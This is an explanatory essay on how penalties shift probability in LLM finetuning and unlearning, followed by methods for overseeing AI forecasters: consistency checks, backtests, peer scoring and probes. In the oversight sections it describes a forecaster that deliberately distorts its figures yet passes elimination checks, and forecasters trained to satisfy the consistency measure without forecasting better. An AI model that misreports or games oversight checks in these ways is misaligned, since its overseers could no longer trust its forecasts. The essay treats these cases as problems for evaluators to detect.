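Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They proved that, in a simple classifier, the penalized option always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. They also ran a small demonstration with 50 options. When all the options were about equally likely, the penalized option's probability spread evenly over the rest. When a few options were likely, penalizing the most likely one raised the other likely options and hardly changed the rest. Penalizing an option with a probability of about 0.001% instead raised the most likely option and lowered all the others, including options that had been fairly likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced these cases.

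Ren and Sutherland's main experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. Usually the model generated neither response, so the rejected one is often something it would almost never produce. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models this way and tracked the probability of many kinds of response. Eventually all of them became less likely, even the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the tokens that the model ranked first at each position. The combined log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

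DPO also raises the probability of one response, so it isn't pure elimination. Ren and Sutherland tested their explanation by first training a model on the rejected responses as well, which made those responses likely, and then running the same DPO training. The squeezing was weaker, as expected if it comes from penalizing unlikely text. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and reduces it with an optimizer that accounts for the curvature.

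### When penalties work well

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) judged nearly the same equations much more favorably in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using only penalties for wrong solutions. Its first-attempt success rate rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76% or 77% from standard methods that also reward right solutions. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 96.9%, the same as before training, while a model trained only with rewards solved 91.2%.

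Zhu and colleagues explain this as redistribution "guided by the model's prior beliefs", because each surviving token's score rises in proportion to its probability. They correctly describe the scores, but under the proportional rule every surviving token's score would rise by the same amount. Raising scores in proportion to probability therefore favours the most probable surviving token more than the model's prior beliefs would justify.

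Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, make a similar objection. Penalizing the top-ranked token can flatten the distribution, while penalizing a lower-ranked one can push probability towards the top. When they trained two models with penalties alone, probability still gathered on the top-ranked token, though more slowly than in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that penalties keep a model's output varied, but that using them alone harmed its reasoning.

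This kind of error probably does less harm in reinforcement learning. The model generates the wrong solutions itself, so the penalties fall mostly on tokens to which it already assigns high probability. If penalizing answer A moves too much probability to another wrong answer, B, the model will soon produce B and be penalized for that too. The penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes. This only helps if the right answer is already among the model's more probable answers, a condition that *ExPO* (2025) also derives from softmax. Unlearning usually penalizes a fixed list of forbidden answers, which does not correct the model if it becomes overconfident in a replacement.

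### What shared weights add

In a real model, no score moves independently, because answers that rely on the same weights change together, as edited facts do. Suppose A and B have similar names, and half of the fall in A's score carries over to B's. B's score then rises by only 0.05 in the first step, instead of 0.3. The probabilities of A, B and C become 35%, 37% and 28%. Because the names are similar, the ratio of B to C shrinks to 1.29 instead of growing to 1.66.

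Ren and Sutherland represent this sharing by a matrix that converts the gradient on the scores into changes in the scores. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends their work, acknowledges that the analysis mostly considers the size of this matrix, although it can also change the direction of an update. The derivation with free scores is therefore a baseline and does not reliably predict what happens to any particular pair of answers.

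Such spillover appeared in the DPO experiments, where rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of the preferred ones, although the training included neither. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget one simple fact and found that this also disrupted other facts. The disruption was smaller, around 8%, for more distant facts. About half of the effect carried over to languages with similar words, and much less to Russian or Portuguese.

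Spillover depends on more than wording. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reversed the usual procedure and trained part of a system to produce wrong answers to science questions. On new questions, plausible wrong answers became much more likely and correct ones less likely, even though that part's training included no correct answers. A right answer and a plausible wrong one are about the same subject and often look alike, so the shared weights must have contained some information about which was correct.

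### What models say instead

The best evidence on unlearning comes from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is trained on facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Gradient ascent, which simply trains against the answers, broke a small Llama model. It output the word "always" over and over in response to a question about what an author's parents did for a living. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler method that pushes less against answers that are already unlikely. Before unlearning, the model's output for which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in was that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the answer was still English, reworded as "She mainly writes in English."

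NPO suppressed one wording of the answer but not the answer itself. Softmax divides probability among strings of text rather than facts, and a sentence's nearest competitor is often another sentence with the same meaning. Li and colleagues collected a range of responses from the original model and tracked their probabilities during training with gradient ascent and with NPO. Under both methods, the most likely responses, which were also the closest in meaning to the forbidden ones, gained probability at first. Under gradient ascent their probabilities later collapsed along with everything else, while under NPO they kept their gains.

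Their remedy is to penalize the model's own most confident responses along with the forbidden one. For the largest of three Llama models, with 5% of the facts to forget, this raised a combined score for forgetting and general ability from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 for a model retrained without those facts. This suits privacy, where every rewording of the forbidden response should be removed. It would be wrong as a model of elimination, because it would also penalize B, the leading suspect after A, even though there is no new evidence against B.

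Other methods leave other replacements:

- Three methods based on gradient ascent mostly made something up. In *REDaCT* (2026), more than 92% of their responses that didn't leak the original facts contained invented details, on two of the three sets of facts.
- Training towards "I don't know" produced refusals for 74%, 13% and 42% of the questions in those three sets.
- A method that pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty sometimes produced strings that weren't language at all, according to *BLADE* (2026).
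- *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers a model's internal activity while it answers, without training it. One steered model kept the form of the original sentence but gave the mother the job of florist and invented a chef for the father.

These differences come largely from what each method optimizes. Invented details are the hardest to interpret. If training rules out a father's real job, the model can reasonably name the next most probable one, as long as it isn't too confident in that answer. But counting invented details doesn't show whether the new job was the second most probable before training.

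A model can also replace a lost answer with the one it learned most recently, regardless of plausibility. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another, without suppressing any. When the model could no longer answer questions about an earlier fact, about 69% of its answers gave the newest fact instead. Yet when the training used repeated statements, the earlier facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them, even though the model no longer gave them as answers.

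Someone could also rule out an answer in words, by training on sentences such as "A did not take the painting". Direct evidence on this is scarce. Ordinary training makes the words of a sentence more likely, so it raises "A" in that sentence and relies on the model's handling of "not" to lower it elsewhere. That could backfire, as the DiCaprio edits suggested. A model can also evidently represent a negation internally without using it when answering. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes of the internal activity of two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, perfectly distinguished true from false negated statements, but both models answered "False" to almost all of them.

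### Belief or by-product

Unlearning and elimination have different correct results. *SoK* (2025), a survey, defines ideal unlearning as matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Such a model lacks the evidence for A but has not been trained to treat A as false. It might still answer that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English because many authors do, and that would be acceptable for unlearning. NPO still falls short of this standard, because its responses were much closer to the originals than the retrained model's were. After a true elimination, A should have zero probability, and the proportional rule normally applies to the rest.

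A redistribution reflects a model's beliefs if the model's earlier probabilities and the news about A are enough to explain it. In the table of steps, B rises from 69% after three steps to 88% after five. The news about A is the same at both points and only the amount of training differs, so the extra nineteen points are a by-product of the training.

A model can be trained directly towards the proportional rule. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) builds a target from the model's original probabilities by setting the forbidden token to zero, removing some of the other tokens as noise, and rescaling the rest. For the suspects, the target would be 0%, 60% and 40%. The method keeps this target fixed because, when the target followed the model's changing probabilities, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token.

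The derivation suggests why. If the trainer recalculates the target from the current probabilities, every step pushes the scores in exactly the same direction as a penalty on A, so B's lead over C keeps growing. With a fixed target, training lowers B's probability once it passes 60%. But then the trainer has calculated the redistribution, so the result isn't evidence that the model would have revised its own probabilities correctly.

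To tell the two apart, a tester could first ask the model how likely B and C are if A is innocent, then train copies of the model against A with different step sizes and losses, stopping each when A reaches the same low probability. The tester would then compare the ratio of B's probability to C's across the copies, counting rewordings of an answer together. If the ratio is similar in every copy and matches the model's earlier answer, it probably reflects something already present in the model. If the ratio depends on the loss, or keeps rising after A's probability is close to zero, it comes from the training rule.

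## Using these checks to oversee forecasters

Suppose a power company is deciding now how to store electricity in 2036, and asks a forecaster which of three methods will be cheapest by then. The forecaster gives 50% to lithium batteries, 30% to flow batteries, which hold their charge in tanks of liquid, and 20% to compressed air. Nobody can check these probabilities against the outcome until 2036, when the company will already have built its storage. Paleka and colleagues point out that long-range questions like this one matter a great deal for decisions, but their answers come too late to help evaluate the forecaster.

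The company can run an elimination check today. If lithium batteries turn out not to be the cheapest, flow batteries should have a 60% chance. Suppose the forecaster gives 40% when asked directly. The company needs to know how much this answer should lower its trust in the forecaster, and how much an answer of 60% should raise it.

### Why experts and old questions aren't enough

The company could ask human experts to review the forecasts. But on questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now do about as well as strong human teams, so an expert who disagrees with a system can't assume it is wrong. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The bots had trailed by 20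 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Only the best bots do this well, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot led a separate Metaculus contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

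Comparisons with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, are more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but it also cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that copies market prices can score well on a benchmark and still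 be no help with a ten-year question that no market covers.

Another option is a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if it didn't know what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the answers may leak into such tests, and that good scores may not carry over to real forecasting. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) describe two leaks. A model that searches the web can find reports written after the event, and a newer model may have read about the event in training. They closed the first leak with a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, from which a model could retrieve only those written before a chosen date. They avoided the second by using models older than the events.

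Ye and colleagues tested nine open models on 216 questions from Polymarket. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179, so retrieval helps even when later information is blocked. The size of the benefit is less certain, because they chose the questions partly by how well the archive supported the eventual outcome.

Their method can't help the power company much, because the typical gap between the cutoff date and the end of a market was 23 days. A ten-year backtest would need a model whose training text stops ten years ago. Some researchers train models only on old text, including a "vintage" model with a 1930 cutoff, but such a model's record would be weak evidence about the forecaster the company is using.

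### The argument for the checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used consistency checks to find mistakes outside forecasting too. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

For eliminations, the argument for relying on such checks could go like this:

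1. The true probabilities are coherent.
2. So if a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong.
3. So a forecaster that keeps failing elimination checks is unreliable.
4. So a forecaster that passes them deserves trust.

A one-off event may not have a true probability, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ever observes one. It is safer to start by assuming that a forecaster who uses a single body of evidence well will make coherent forecasts. But separate forecasts may rest on different evidence. In Yuan and colleagues' election example, the forecaster might have considered party nominations for one question and the economy for the other. Each forecast could be reasonable given its evidence, but if the two conflict, at least one must have left out something relevant. The argument therefore still holds as far as the third step.

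The last step doesn't follow. Andrews and Sarkar build on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of forecasts offers no guaranteed profit exactly when some probability distribution fits them all, whether or not that distribution is right. Their example of a coherent forecaster is one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. An elimination check doesn't help against such certainty, because if A has a probability of 100%, the formula for B given not-A divides zero by zero, and any answer passes.

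Less extreme forecasters can pass too. Suppose a program gives each option one point for every letter in its name and divides by the total. Three options with names of 10, 6 and 4 letters get 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the first option, the other two get 60% and 40%, as the proportional rule requires. Any forecaster that rescales its numbers as a last step can pass this way, however poor the original numbers were.

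A forecaster that always gives base rates, meaning how often each kind of outcome has happened in the past, passes every check. If three parties have won 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's elections, it gives those figures before every election, regardless of the polls. It may even be fairly accurate. Nearly all the entertainment questions in *Hindcast* asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and the answer was nearly always no. Models without the archive stayed near the base rate and were usually right, while models with access to it often treated fans' excitement as evidence and did worse. But a base-rate forecaster can't help a record company decide which song to promote, because it gives every song a low probability.

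A forecaster can also make coherent forecasts from false beliefs. If it assumes that a repealed subsidy for flow batteries is still in force, its forecasts about storage may all be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Deliberately misreported forecasts can be coherent too. Suppose a forecaster's honest figures are 50% for lithium, 30% for flow batteries and 20% for the remaining option, but it makes flow batteries look four times as likely relative to the alternatives. It then reports 26%, 63% and 11%, and gives flow batteries 86% if lithium is ruled out. These figures pass the check because 63 / (63 + 11) is about 0.86, allowing for rounding.

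Passing a check is still some evidence that a forecaster is good. Suppose half of all forecasters are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones pass a certain check. A pass then raises the probability that a forecaster is good from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Earlier studies found correlations between consistency and accuracy, which suggest that good forecasters do pass more often. But if developers train the bad ones until 90% of them also pass, a pass leaves the company's estimate at 50%.

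### What one failure tells

The power company's forecaster gave flow batteries 30% overall, but only 40% if lithium is ruled out. Changing any one of its three numbers would remove the contradiction:

| Changed forecast | Lithium cheapest | Flow cheapest | Flow, if not lithium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Conditional | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Flow | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Lithium | 25% | 30% | 40% |

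The numbers give no reason to prefer one of these changes over the others. The mistake may also be smaller than the 20-point gap between the direct and implied answers suggests. If the forecaster had said 45% for lithium, 25% for flow and 45% for flow if lithium is ruled out, the figures would almost agree, since 0.55 × 0.45 is about 0.25. An exact calculation shows that the contradiction proves only that at least one of the three forecasts is off by 5.1 points or more.

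Small random errors can produce a gap like this. Write a for the forecast for A and b for the forecast for B. If their errors are small and independent, the typical error in the value they imply for B given not-A is about

√[ (error in b / (1 − a))² + (b × error in a / (1 − a)²)² ].

With forecasts of 50% for a and 30% for b, each with a typical error of 5 points, the error in b adds 10 points of error to the implied answer and the error in a adds 6. The combined error is about 12 points, because independent errors partly cancel. If the direct answer also has a typical error of 5 points, the gap between the direct and implied answers will typically be about 13 points. A forecaster with no systematic fault would show a gap of 20 points or more about one time in nine.

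The implied value becomes useless when one option is a strong favourite. Suppose lithium had been at 90%, flow at 6% and compressed air at 4%. Flow's implied probability without lithium is still 60%, but the formula gives an error of 58 points. If the forecaster had put lithium at 85%, the implied value would be 40%, and at 95% it would be an impossible 120%.

A forecaster's errors may also be related. If the forecasts for lithium and flow are both five points too high, the implied value rises from 60% to 78%. If the lithium forecast is five points too high and the flow forecast is five points too low, the implied value falls only to 56%. So the check is good at catching a forecaster that overrates every option but poor at catching one that moves probability between options.

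Even a single failed check can be useful if a decision depends on the probability being checked. Suppose the company would invest in flow batteries as a backup only if they had at least a 50% chance of being cheapest when lithium isn't. The direct answer of 40% is below that threshold, and the implied answer of 60% is above it. The company doesn't know which is right, but it has learned that it shouldn't base the decision on either number yet.

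### Training a forecaster to pass

Developers have good reasons to make forecasters more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* proposes a training penalty for incoherence, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from their bets as a training signal. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on the consistency measure without forecasting better. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people target it.

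The arithmetic of an elimination penalty shows how this might happen. A simple penalty is the square of the mismatch,

( F(not-A) × F(B given not-A) − F(B) )².

Suppose gradient descent can change all three forecasts freely, starting from the company's figures of 50% for lithium, 40% for flow batteries if lithium is ruled out, and 30% for flow batteries overall. For every point it takes off the overall flow forecast, it initially adds only half a point to the conditional forecast and 0.4 points to the forecast that lithium won't be cheapest. Training ends with lithium at 47%, flow at 44% if lithium is ruled out, and flow at 23% overall.

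These figures are coherent. But if the only original mistake was the conditional forecast, which should have been 60%, training has left it 16 points too low and made a correct forecast for flow batteries wrong. The penalty changes the flow forecast most because of its formula, regardless of the evidence about batteries. Real forecasts share weights and wouldn't move this freely, but the penalty still wouldn't provide information about which of them is wrong. Yuan and colleagues' training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known answers, which does provide that information. ArbitrageForecaster, which used only the consistency rules, sometimes made forecasts less accurate.

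Another objection is that penalizing departures from Bayes' rule may discourage useful ones. Chen, Jörke and colleagues found that models' rules of thumb often led to better results than exact updating did. An elimination check has the same problem if the tester treats the implied value as the right answer. For example, the words "if lithium batteries are not the cheapest" might lead the forecaster to look more closely at compressed air and find that its cost has recently fallen. In that case, the conditional forecast of 40% may be the best of the three, and the separate forecast for flow batteries should fall to 20%. Marking the 40% as an error would discourage the forecaster from using what it found.

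This is a good reason not to penalize the conditional forecast by itself. It doesn't justify leaving the contradiction in place, because the company would still be planning with a 30% figure that its own forecaster has reason to lower.

### A defensible procedure

A tester should start with a complete list of options in which the favourite has a probability of around 50% and the others' probabilities are far apart. The condition should be the exact opposite of the outcome in the first question, "if lithium batteries are not the cheapest of the three in 2036", not a related event such as a lithium shortage.

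When testing the forecaster, the company should ask each question in a separate conversation. For actual planning, it should ask about all the options together, which makes models much more coherent. The test may therefore make the forecaster look worse than it is in use. The test is still worth running, because different people in the company will probably ask about lithium and flow batteries on different days.

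The tester should ask each question several times and average the answers. If random error typically produces a gap of 13 points, averaging ten runs reduces it to about 4, which is enough to detect a forecaster that leaves flow batteries at 30% when it should give 60%. An equal split gives 55%, and it takes about 26 runs for that 5-point gap to be twice its typical error. With starting probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, two or three runs are enough, because an equal split then gives 70% instead of 90%. Averaging does not remove errors that are the same in every run.

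The checks should also vary, and the forecaster should have no way to recognize them. Otherwise, a developer could add a rule that divides by the remaining probability whenever a question contains "if not". A tester can mix the checks with ordinary requests, choose at random which option to exclude, and include other logical relations. Paleka and colleagues suggest random sampling for training, as well as a second AI system that looks for checks the forecaster is likely to fail. Adding questions can only help to expose incoherence because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, their measure of incoherence never falls when a tester adds events to a set. Passing three checks is therefore much weaker evidence of coherence than passing three hundred.

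Finally, the tester needs some questions that resolve soon, because only outcomes can show that a coherent forecaster is wrong. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 independent events a 70% chance each, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen, so 100 questions can reveal only fairly large errors. Conditional forecasts take longer to test, since a forecast for B if A loses can be scored only when A loses. To score 100 such forecasts, the tester needs about 200 questions if A has a 50% chance of winning each time, and about 1,000 if A has a 90% chance.

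These questions should be as similar as possible to the ones that matter. In *Hindcast*, access to the archive corrected more answers than it spoiled on sports and awards, but spoiled more than it corrected on entertainment and politics. On markets that stayed open for a long time, it spoiled 144 answers and corrected 106. A good record of forecasting next month's prices is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster will be accurate about 2036.

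Using the resolved questions to correct a forecaster's probabilities can make them less coherent. Yuan and colleagues tried Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust every new forecast. The errors on partitions grew by 28%, and the Brier score became slightly worse. The curve adjusts each probability separately, so the results may not add up to 100%. For example, a curve that makes forecasts more extreme might turn 50%, 30% and 20% into 50%, 22% and 11%, which add up to only 83%. A tester should therefore run the elimination check after any correction, on the forecasts that users will receive.

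### Scoring against other models

Another way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to compare a forecaster with its peers. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) scores each forecast against a combination of other models' forecasts instead of the eventual outcome. On existing data, these scores correlated strongly with Brier scores. They were almost as good as Brier scores at predicting future performance, and they varied much less over time.

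The method of combining forecasts matters a great deal. Simple averages and medians sometimes did poorly, but Hege and Kutyniok got consistently strong results by averaging the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then making the result more extreme. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have average log-odds that correspond to about 71%. Multiplying these log-odds by 1.5 gives 79%. One reason to make the result more extreme is that each model may have only part of the evidence and so stay closer to 50% than it would with all of it.

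The method works because of how the Brier score behaves. If an event has a true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so a tester who knew q could rank forecasters by the first term alone. This would also avoid the luck of a single outcome, which gives a 70% forecast a score of either 0.09 or 0.49. The combined forecast takes the place of q. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), this works only if the combined forecast is an unbiased substitute for the truth.

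Models that learned from similar text may well share a bias. Suppose the true chance of flow batteries meeting some target is 60%, but every other model draws on the same optimistic report and gives 80%. A forecaster that correctly gives 60% gets a penalty of 0.04, and one that repeats the error gets none. This is a serious weakness for a ten-year forecast, where a shared wrong assumption has plenty of time to matter.

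Peer scores and elimination checks therefore catch different faults:

| Forecaster | Elimination check | Score against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the letters in names | Passes | Poor |
| Has a false picture that the other models share | Passes | Good |
| Leaves B unchanged when A is excluded, as the other models do | Fails | Good |
| Notices evidence that the other models miss | Passes if coherent | Poor |

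The two methods can also conflict. If every model gives three options 50%, 30% and 20%, and the tester makes each combined forecast more extreme by a factor of 1.5, the targets are 50%, 22% and 11%. These add up to only 83%, so a forecaster whose probabilities add up to 100% would lose points even if it agreed exactly with all the others. Rescaling the targets to add up to 100% would fix this.

### Reading a forecaster's internal activity

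A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, doesn't depend on other models' outputs. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a forecaster's answer would be correct. Their main subject was an eight-billion-weight model trained for forecasting. When it stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe's average calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a general-purpose model, the figures were 0.054 and 0.287.

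This doesn't necessarily mean that the probe found knowledge the forecaster wasn't reporting. Given one right and one wrong answer, both the probe and the stated confidence rated the right one higher about 76% of the time. Since they ranked answers equally well, a simple correction to the stated confidence might have produced much of the same improvement. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a model's corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125) than a probe (0.143). The probe for GLM-4.5-Air, a larger general-purpose model, is more likely to have found unreported knowledge, because it ranked forecasting answers better than the model's stated confidence did.

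Probes may be more useful for finding out what influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than five points, but in 107 of them (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. Some of those changes in probability may have been random, since each figure was an average of only three runs. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases, and in 84% of all the prompt changes, including some with an invented article.

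Reading a forecaster's reasons may not resolve a failed elimination check, because the reasons may leave out what moved the number. In a larger model of the same family, much of the forecast was fixed before the reasoning began. When made to answer immediately, the model gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

Like a calibration test, a probe is hard to use for long-range forecasts because it needs resolved questions to learn from. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from the training questions, the main probe's calibration error rose to 0.140, still lower than the stated confidence's error of 0.178. The probe also estimates whether an answer is correct, which isn't the same as the probability of B given not-A. To use a probe in an elimination check, a tester could train it on many resolved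 yes-or-no questions of the form "If A does not win, will B?" and compare its estimate for a new question with the value implied by the separate forecasts. If the probe's estimate matched the implied value but the stated answer didn't, the forecaster more likely made a mistake in answering the conditional question than in forecasting A and B.
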